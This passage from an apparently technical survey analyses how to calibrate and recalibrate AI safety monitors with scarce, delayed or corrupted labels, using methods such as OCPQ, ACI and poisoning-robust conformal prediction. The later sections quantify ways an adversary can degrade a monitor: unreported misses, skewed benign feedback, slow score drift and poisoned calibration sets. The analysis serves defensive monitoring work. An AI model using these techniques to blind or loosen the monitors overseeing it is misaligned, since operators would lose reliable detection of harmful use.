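Ge and colleagues avoid the loop described above by starting with sets that contain every label and shrinking them only when the evidence allows. After t cases, their method adds a margin of √(log T / t) to its estimate of the error rate, where T is the planned total. When a set misses the true label, the method records the current threshold in place of the unobserved score. It never enlarges the sets again. If all cases are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − 2/T the threshold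 is never too strict during the run. With T = 10,000 and a 10% error target, the margin alone exceeds the target for the first 921 cases, so until then every set contains every label.

A method that never enlarges its sets can't respond to harmful drift. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops the assumption of independent draws and allows an adversary who reacts to earlier decisions. Its method picks among K candidate thresholds at random, favouring those that have done well. When a threshold proves too strict for a case, the method also uses the fact that every stricter one would have failed. With high probability, its average regret over T rounds shrinks roughly as √(K log K / T). Low regret puts an upper limit on the error rate, but the guarantee doesn't prevent the sets from being larger than necessary.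 In a test on ImageNet photographs with a changing score function, the error rate approached the 15% target, but the sets were larger than those of Bastani and colleagues' MVP, which saw every label.

Most monitors don't have this problem, because they compute a score for every item and choose between only two labels. Once the operator learns that an unflagged item was a violation, the feedback for that item is complete. Semi-bandit methods assume that the operator learns when an error has occurred, but an operator who reviews only alarms doesn't learn about missed violations. These methods could help a monitor that also names the kind of violation, if users can tell it that all its suggestions were wrong.

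### Labels obtained only by deferring

A system may also get labels only for the cases it hands over. In a cascade like Pona and colleagues', the probe decides most requests alone, and nobody checks those decisions. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* presents a method for this setting, Online Conformal Prediction with Queries (OCPQ). For each item, OCPQ either outputs a set of labels or queries the true label, but never both.

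OCPQ chooses among a fixed list M of thresholds between 0 and 1. With threshold m, the set contains every label whose predicted probability is within m of the highest. A threshold of 0 gives only the most likely label, and a threshold of 1 gives all of them. The method runs for T rounds:

1. With probability ε, query the true label and output no prediction.
2. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random, with probability proportional to exp(ηZ), where Z is that threshold's running total and η is a learning rate. Output the corresponding set.
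3. After a query, work out the reward R that each threshold would have earned. This is 0 if its set would have missed the label, and 1 − m(1 − β) otherwise. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how much coverage matters compared with small sets.
4. Add 1 − (1 − R)/ε to each threshold's total after a query, and add 1 to every total after a prediction.

The amounts added in the last step make the totals correct on average. The expected addition is (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (1 − (1 − R)/ε), which equals R. The method can therefore compare thresholds fairly without any feedback on whether the sets it output were right.

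The coverage guarantee follows from comparing OCPQ with a fixed threshold of 1. With that threshold, the set always covers the label and the reward is β in every round, so the best fixed threshold has a total reward of at least βT over T rounds. If OCPQ's total reward is at most N lower than that of the best fixed threshold, it is at least βT − N. The reward in each round is at most 1, and is positive only if the set covers the label, so OCPQ's sets must cover the label in at least βT − N rounds.

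In expectation, N/T is at most

ln|M| / (ηT) + ε + η/ε.

The middle term is the cost of the queries, which count as misses because they produce no prediction. The last term grows when queries are rare, because each one then gets a larger weight and the totals become noisier. Setting ε = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3) √(ln|M|) balances these costs and gives

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln|M|) + 1) / T^(1/3).

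With 32 thresholds and a million rounds, OCPQ makes about 10,000 queries, and its expected coverage is at most 4.7 percentage points below β. The queries account for one point of that bound, and learning which threshold works accounts for the other 3.7. A separate bound applies to the coverage in a single run, which is at most 13.1 points below β with 95% confidence.

Both bounds hold for any stream that an oblivious adversary fixes in advance. In the worst case, no method for this setting can make regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3), except in the trivial case β = 1, where always including every label is optimal. If labels arrive up to n rounds late, the operator can run n copies of OCPQ in turn, but this multiplies both the query share and the shortfall by n^(1/3). With a delay of 1,000 rounds, the operator in the example would need to query 10% of inputs, and the shortfall could reach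 47 points.

The comparison of OCPQ with ACI used the safety prompts described earlier, which come from the WildGuardMix data set. The monitor was DistilBERT, a small text classifier rather than a probe. ACI used the label of every prompt, while OCPQ queried labels for 4.9% of the ordinary prompts and 5.4% of the adversarial rewrites. ACI produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the difference in size was small considering how many more labels ACI used.

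The results also show that the bound is weak on short streams. With 64 thresholds and β = 75%, OCPQ's sets included the correct label for 72.1% of the 6,404 adversarial prompts, counting queries as misses, but the guarantee was only 48%. The average set contained three of the 14 labels. If a set includes both "safe" and a risk category, the operator still has to decide what to do with the prompt.

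The ordinary and adversarial prompts also formed two separate streams, each in random order, so this experiment did not test a shift during deployment. A test on images did so by switching the stream to distorted pictures after 10,000 clean ones. OCPQ recovered quickly, and coverage stayed above the guaranteed level.

OCPQ often covers more than β requires, which makes its sets larger than necessary. An adaptive version estimates past coverage from the queries and adjusts β at the start of each new period. On image data, this brought coverage closer to the target, especially on the harder data sets. There is no proof that coverage converges to the target.

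The bound is nearly useless for rare violations. If one input in 10,000 is a violation, a monitor that labels every input benign has 99.99% coverage. Over a million inputs, a shortfall of 4.7 points allows 47,000 errors, but only 100 of the inputs are violations. OCPQ could bound the miss rate only on a stream made up entirely of violations, and to produce that stream an operator would already have to know which inputs are violations.

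### Finding rare violations

OCPQ's 10,000 queries would also find only about one violation, as would any uniform 1% audit of a million inputs containing 100 violations. Such an audit has a 37% chance of finding none. At one minute per item, reviewers would spend about 167 hours for each violation found.

To collect the 59 violations needed to certify a 5% miss rate, the company would have to process 59 million inputs and label 590,000 of them. Collecting 59 labelled benign items would take an afternoon. The long-run bound needs 1,050 labelled violations, which would require 1.05 billion inputs and 10.5 million labels.

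A score-weighted audit can find more violations than a uniform audit while still describing all traffic. It selects high-scoring items more often and compensates by weighting each selected item by 1/p, where p is the item's probability of selection. The operator can then estimate the total number of missed violations by adding up the weights of the ones the audit finds.

In the earlier example, benign scores are centred on 0, violation scores are centred on 3, and the threshold is 1.64. Suppose reviewers check every alarm. Out of 100 million inputs, 10,000 are violations, and the monitor misses 877 of them. Most of these score just below the threshold, between 1 and 1.64. The table compares three ways of allocating a million additional labels to unflagged items.

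| How the audit divides its labels | Missed violations found | Standard deviation of the estimated total (true total 877) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly over all unflagged items | 9 | 290 |
| 90% on scores from 1 to 1.64, 10% below 1 | 54 | 450 |
| 40% on scores from 1 to 1.64, 60% below 1 | 26 | 220 |

The audit that finds the most violations gives the worst estimate of how many were missed. It selects only one in 841 items with scores below 1, so each violation it finds there adds 841 to the estimated total. Dropping those items would remove this noise, but the audit would then count only the 650 or so missed violations that score above 1. Concentrating labels on high scores is better for collecting training examples, while spreading them more evenly is better for measuring the miss rate.

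Active labelling picks the items whose labels seem most informative, such as those on which two classifiers disagree. Zhao and colleagues used it on a robot that had learned to wipe a line with a sponge. The robot requested the correct action from a human whenever its prediction interval became too wide. After the human changed technique in the original 2024 tests, it made more requests than a robot that relied on disagreement between several models, so it learned the new technique faster.

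Labels chosen by a fixed rule like this describe only the kind of item the rule selects, so they may never include new attacks that the probe confidently scores as benign. The operator can restore a guarantee for all traffic by also giving every other item a small, known chance of selection, though violations found this way get very large weights. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* proves that, in the worst case, adjusting OCPQ's query rate to the input and past results gives no better regret or coverage than a fixed rate. Active labelling therefore helps only if the operator can still use the score, or something else observable, to tell where violations are likely.

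Red-teaming avoids this search because testers write the attacks themselves. If the monitor catches 59 out of 59 independent attacks, the operator can state with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of attacks like these. But real attackers may write different ones. Kramár and colleagues' probe missed about five times as many attacks after a language model rewrote them, so a guarantee based on the original attacks would have been badly wrong for the rewritten ones. Red-team results are good evidence that a monitor fails but much weaker evidence that it works on real traffic.

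### Labels for retraining the probe

If the scores no longer separate violations from benign items, the operator has to retrain the probe, which may take few labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. These conversations aren't necessarily violations. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data sets that differed substantially from them.

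McKenzie and colleagues then trained the probes further on labelled examples from the target data sets, half of them high-stakes. Just 32 examples improved performance significantly. With more examples, up to a maximum of 256, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the conversations. Probes trained first on the synthetic data did better than probes trained only on the target examples, though the advantage shrank as the number of target examples grew.

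These gains are in AUROC, not in detection at a low false-alarm rate. Before the extra training, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false alarms, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. GPT-4o also labelled the evaluation data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with its labels.

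A balanced set of 32 examples contains 16 violations. If one input in 10,000 is a violation, finding 16 by labelling inputs uniformly at random would take about 160,000 labels. The operator can instead find violations through red-team attacks or a score-weighted search, because no guarantee depends on the training examples being representative. Violations from reviewed alarms are the easiest to get but probably the least useful, since the probe already catches them.

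The retrained probe needs a new threshold, and the operator can't use the training examples to set it. With 75 labelled benign items from current traffic, an operator could use 16 for training and the other 59 to certify a 5% false-alarm rate. Certifying a 5% miss rate as well would take at least 59 violations that weren't used in training.

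## How can an adversary exploit the feedback?

Some recalibration labels come from people who care which way the threshold moves. Users report missed violations and complain about false alarms, and the traffic that reviewers label includes whatever attackers choose to send. ACI's long-run guarantee holds for any data stream, even one that an attacker designs, but it assumes that the operator learns the truth about every labelled violation. It also limits only the average miss rate, so an attacker can get a few important violations through while the average stays within the limit. Attackers can also craft inputs that evade activation monitors directly, and no rule for moving the threshold prevents this.

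### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

An oblivious adversary fixes the whole data stream before the monitor starts, while an adaptive adversary chooses each item after seeing how the monitor handled earlier ones. For example, a user might reword a request after it is blocked. The table shows the strongest adversary that each method's theorem covers, assuming all feedback is true.

| Method | Strongest adversary covered | Feedback the theorem assumes |
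|---|---|---|
| Certified or split conformal threshold | None, because the data must be independent or exchangeable | None after calibration |
| ACI with a fixed step | Adaptive | The outcome for every violation that counts towards the bound |
| MVP | Adaptive | Every label |
| Semi-bandit method of Yang and colleagues | Adaptive | Whether each set contained the label, and the label itself if it did |
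| OCPQ | Oblivious | Labels for random queries only |

ACI's guarantee holds against adaptive adversaries because its proof involves no probability. Methods that choose thresholds at random need a more careful proof, since an attacker may learn from past choices which thresholds the method is currently most likely to choose. OCPQ has no such proof. Yet *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* suggests, among other uses, a probe that escalates some requests to a person, and users would react to the probe's decisions.

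The bound is loose because it has to hold against adaptive adversaries even when the method gets little feedback. Yang and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 ImageNet images with 200 candidate thresholds. For a run of that size, the main terms of their bound allow an error rate about 40 percentage points above the target, at 95% confidence. The bound also has a remainder term that contains the excess error rate it is supposed to limit. Comparing the method directly with the threshold that includes every label avoids this circularity. That threshold never misses, and each miss adds more to the method's loss than a covered label does, so a method with low regret can't miss often.

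### What false reports do to the bound

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, allow any pattern of false reports, whether random or malicious. Suppose a monitor uses the miss rule on K violations with scores between 0 and 1. Let U be the number of misses that the operator records as catches, and F the number of catches recorded as misses. The average miss rate then differs from the target α by at most

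(1 + η)/(ηK) + |F − U|/K + max(αU, (1 − α)F)/K.

- The first term is the ordinary ACI bound, which shrinks as labels accumulate.
- The second term measures the imbalance between the two kinds of false report. The rule keeps the recorded miss rate near α, so if U is larger than F, the true number of misses is higher than the recorded number by U − F.
- The third term allows for a threshold that leaves the range of scores. Below 0 the monitor catches everything, and true reports would pull the threshold back up, but false reports of misses can push it down further.

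Imbalance matters most because equal numbers of the two errors cancel in the second term, while a lasting imbalance biases the miss rate however long the monitor runs. For an operator who only wants an upper limit on misses, the steps of the proof give a simpler result. If the threshold starts at t_1, the total number of misses is at most

αK + U − αF + t_1/η + (1 − α).

Each miss recorded as a catch therefore allows at most one extra miss. Suppressing reports in this way helps an adversary who wants violations to get through. Invented misses can't raise the total number of misses, but they lower the threshold and cause false alarms, which helps an adversary who wants to overwhelm the reviewers.

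### When half of all misses go unreported

Suppose the company records a violation as caught unless someone reports a miss, and half the misses, chosen at random, go unreported. The rule moves the threshold until the recorded miss rate is 5%. Since the record contains only half the misses, the true miss rate is 10%. In the bound, U is then 5% of K, so the second term accounts for the whole gap between the recorded and true rates.

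In general, if a share u of misses goes unreported, the true miss rate settles at α/(1 − u).

| Share of misses unreported | Recorded miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 100% |

If reviewers instead label the unreported misses as benign, those misses drop out of the record of violations and don't move the threshold. When half the misses are lost this way, the true miss rate settles at 9.5%. More labels don't help in either case, and the company can't see the problem in its own records.

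### Mistakes by honest labellers

Accidental errors by reviewers and labelling models affect the threshold in the same way as deliberate ones. Suppose each record of a catch or a miss is wrong with probability p. At a target miss rate α of 5%, there are 19 catches for every miss, so far more catches are recorded as misses than the reverse. The true miss rate settles at (α − p)/(1 − 2p), which is 3.1% when p = 2%. It is zero when p = 5%, because even a monitor that catches everything then has a recorded miss rate of 5%. If p is higher, the threshold keeps falling until the monitor flags all traffic.

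Mislabelled benign items can do even more damage when violations are rare. In the earlier example, benign scores are centred on 0 and violation scores on 3. If violations make up 1% of a random sample and reviewers wrongly label only 1% of benign items as violations, about half of the items labelled as violations are benign, and nearly all of these count as misses at first. To get the recorded miss rate down to 5%, the miss rule has to lower the threshold until it flags about 90% of benign traffic, compared with 8.8% if the labels were correct.

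In *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in image classification. They replaced 15% of ImageNet labels with random ones and set a 90% coverage target. A random label is seldom in a small prediction set, so it usually counts as a miss and enlarges later sets. With ACI and a changing step size, coverage overshot the target by 8.4 percentage points and the average set contained 171 labels. Subtracting the average effect of random labels from the loss reduced the coverage error to 0.2 points and the average set to 13 labels.

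The correction requires a known error rate and mistakes spread evenly over all classes. Reviewers probably make more mistakes on ambiguous items, which often score near the threshold. If a language model does the labelling, its errors may fall mostly on violations that the monitor also misses, which is the harmful kind of imbalance.

### Filtering and compensation

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, filtering, overrides reports that cannot be true. When the threshold is below 0, the monitor catches every violation, so the rule ignores any report of a miss and raises the threshold. When the threshold is at or above the highest possible score, the rule records a miss whatever the report says. Filtering removes the third term from the bound and requires no extra labels, only known limits on the scores. But while the threshold is within those limits, the rule accepts every report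 as given. If half of all misses go unreported, the threshold settles within the limits, so filtering leaves the miss rate at 10%.

The second remedy, compensation, adds a correction for errors inside the range. If reports are wrong at random with probability p, the method replaces each outcome (1 for a miss, 0 for a catch) with

(outcome − p)/(1 − 2p),

which is correct on average. With p = 10%, a recorded miss counts as 1.125 misses and a recorded catch as −0.125.

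The method estimates p in special rounds where the true outcome is certain in advance. In most of these rounds it outputs every possible label, which can't miss, and in the rest it outputs none, which always misses. It then checks whether the report matches the true outcome. A monitor using this method would have to let some violations through on purpose. An operator could avoid that by giving reviewers test items with known labels, though this measures only the reviewers' mistakes and not missing reports from users.

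In a test on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images with random false reports and a 90% target, standard ACI's coverage rose to nearly 100% and its prediction sets grew to include almost all 100 classes. Filtering brought coverage closer to the target, and compensation with 50 special rounds kept it near the target even when errors were frequent.

The correction can do harm if misses and catches are not equally likely to be misreported. Suppose half of all misses go unreported but every catch is recorded correctly. With a 5% target, about 2.5% of the reports in the special rounds would be wrong, all of them for misses. The method would also discount many recorded misses as false, and the true miss rate would be 14.5%, compared with 10% without the correction. An operator who knows that the errors go only one way can instead count each recorded miss as two, but this works only while half of all misses go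 unreported.

Wang and colleagues also consider persistent errors, such as those from a faulty sensor. Their method checks whether reports are false at the start of each block of rounds and assumes the result holds until the next check. In a test on ratings of 15,557 photographs, half of all reports were wrong, but the false reports came in long runs, and frequent checks kept coverage near the target. The bound grows with the share of rounds in which the result of the block's first check no longer holds, so it gives no useful protection against an attacker who reports truthfully during checks and falsely otherwise.

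### Influence without false labels

Attackers can also influence the threshold when every label is correct. Suppose one source supplies a share s of the labelled violations, all of them easy to catch. The miss rule still holds the overall miss rate at α, so the miss rate on everyone else's violations rises to α/(1 − s), the same formula as for unreported misses. With α = 5%, a source that supplies half of the labelled violations doubles the miss rate on the rest to 10%, and the guarantee still holds because it covers only the overall rate.

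The false-alarm rule is vulnerable to much smaller shares. In the earlier example, a 5% target sets the threshold at 1.64, and the monitor misses 8.8% of violations. Suppose 3% of labelled benign items come from a source whose harmless requests always score very high. These items account for most of the false alarms the target allows, so the threshold rises to 2.04 and the miss rate to 17%. If the share is 6% and those items all score 4, the threshold rises to about 4 and the monitor misses 84% of violations. Any source that supplies more than the target share of labelled benign traffic can raise the threshold to the level of its own items' scores.

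*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the damage an adaptive attacker can do to an algorithm that learns from each new item. The paper assumes that each item comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε and that the attacker can see the learner's whole history. In the simplest case, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of a mean. If the attacker always sends a value at distance D from the benign mean, the estimate shifts by εD in the long run, regardless of the step size.

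Bose and colleagues consider two defences. One adds random noise, and the other, regularisation, pulls the estimate towards zero. In the running-mean case, regularisation of strength σ divides the long-run estimate by 1 + σ. With σ = 1, the attacker has half as much influence, but the estimate is also half what it should be when nobody attacks. They therefore choose the strength by weighing the error on clean data against the certified worst case. Their certificates cover mean estimation and linear classifiers, but not rules that move a threshold.

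### Slow changes in a rolling reference

An adversary can evade a drift test that uses recent traffic as its baseline by shifting scores gradually. Suppose a test compares the mean score of each 1,000 items with that of the previous 1,000 and alerts at a difference of 0.25. Scores have a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rises by 0.1 from each window to the next. After 20 windows the mean has risen by 2, but the chance of any alert is below 1%. A test against the original 1,000 items would usually alert by the third window. If the operator also sets the monitor's threshold at the 95th percentile of the latest window, the threshold rises from 1.64 to 3.64, and the monitor then misses 74% of violations that still score around 3.

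*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analyses a detector that learns from a limited window of recent network traffic. It considers attackers who control only a fixed share of that traffic, or who must keep the detector's false-positive rate low to avoid attention. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that commonly used drift detectors all miss some patterns of drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed classifier, although attackers change their behaviour in response to it.

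An attacker may also want to cause alerts. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) notes that artificial drift during a stable period can trigger a false alert and use up scarce labels. If a monitor has certified thresholds, each alert can also lead to another calibration attempt. When all attempts share one error allowance, each needs more benign items than the one before.

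### Poisoned calibration sets

A company that recalibrates from scratch avoids the feedback loop, but attackers may have contributed to the new calibration set. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) assumes that an attacker has altered at most k calibration items, changing either their inputs, within fixed limits, or their labels. Its method searches all data sets that could have been the clean original and uses the most cautious threshold any of them would give. This preserves the average-case coverage guarantee.

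If a monitor is calibrated on benign scores, an attacker can break the false-alarm guarantee by replacing high scores with low ones, which lowers the threshold. If the attacker replaces at most k scores, at least r − k of the r largest clean scores remain. So if the clean data would certify the r-th largest score as the threshold, the company can use the (r − k)-th largest score in the altered data and keep the guarantee. The table shows how many benign items the company needs for a 5% false-alarm limit at 95% confidence.

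| Altered scores tolerated | Benign items needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 5 | 208 |
| 10 | 336 |

The extra caution raises the miss rate. With 372 benign items, the company would normally use the 12th largest score as its threshold. To tolerate five altered scores, it must use the 7th largest, which raises the typical miss rate in the normal-score example from 12.5% to 18%. If the attacker instead replaces five low scores with very high ones, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the miss rate rises to about 33%. The rule can't protect against an attacker who supplies 5% or more of the calibration set, because no usable rank is left.

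Scholten and Günnemann's *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also considers an attacker who can add and delete items. It divides the calibration data into separate parts, computes a prediction set from each, and keeps the labels that enough of the sets contain. Each item's content alone determines its part, so adding or deleting one item affects only one part. A monitor could similarly set a threshold from each part and raise an alarm only when enough of the thresholds are crossed. Each part needs enough data of its own, so five parts with separate 95% certificates would need at least 295 benign items.

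### Defences and their costs

Comparing new traffic with a fixed reference sample from before deployment reveals slow changes that a rolling reference misses because it is updated with that traffic. But harmless changes also accumulate, so alerts become more frequent and less informative as the sample ages. Replacing the sample safely requires new labels from a trusted source.

**Randomised audits.** If the operator picks items at random and has them labelled, attackers can't decide which misses go unreported. The betting test described earlier needs about 160 randomly chosen violations to detect that the true miss rate is 10% instead of 5%. If violations make up 1% of traffic, reviewers have to label about 16,000 items to find that many. The audit works only if attackers can't predict which items it will select.

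One defence is to cap the share of labelled violations that any source can supply. With a 10% cap, the formula above limits the miss rate on everyone else's violations to 5.6%. An attacker with many accounts can get around a per-account cap. A cap also discards or down-weights labels from large legitimate customers, so the guarantee no longer applies to the traffic as a whole.

**Independent labelling.** A second reviewer doubles the labour, and the benefit depends on how the company combines the two answers. Suppose each reviewer independently overlooks half of the misses and wrongly labels 1% of benign items as violations. If one reviewer's report is enough to count an item as a violation, 25% of misses go unreported and the true miss rate falls from 10% with a single reviewer to 6.7%, but the share of mislabelled benign items almost doubles. If both reviewers must agree, hardly any benign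 items are mislabelled, but 75% of misses go unreported and the true miss rate rises to 20%. A third reviewer could settle disagreements. Two copies of one language model would tend to make the same mistakes, so they wouldn't count as independent.

Keeping the threshold within a fixed range limits the damage from false feedback, but it gives up part of the long-run guarantee. A ceiling, as noted earlier, preserves the upper bound on misses, whereas a floor caps false alarms but removes that bound. In the normal-score example, a floor of 1 keeps false alarms at or below 16%. But if the average violation score falls from 3 to 1, the monitor misses half of all violations for as long as the shift lasts, because the threshold can't fall any further.

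Limiting how fast the threshold can move can also break the guarantee. Suppose the company updates the threshold each night, by at most 0.05 in either direction. One day, 500 violations score just below the threshold and get through. The next day, 500 violations score high and the monitor catches them all. If these two days keep alternating, the threshold moves down and up by 0.05 and the average miss rate stays at 50%. Without the limit, the day of misses would lower the threshold far more than the day of catches would raise it.

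**Human approval before loosening.** The company can avoid both problems by letting the threshold fall automatically after misses but requiring a person to approve any rise. Delaying or refusing a rise preserves the upper limit on total misses, except for unreported ones. However, invented misses can now lower the threshold quickly, and reviewers must handle the extra false alarms until someone approves a rise. The approver also needs evidence from a random audit, because a record that omits half of the misses would make a higher threshold look safe.
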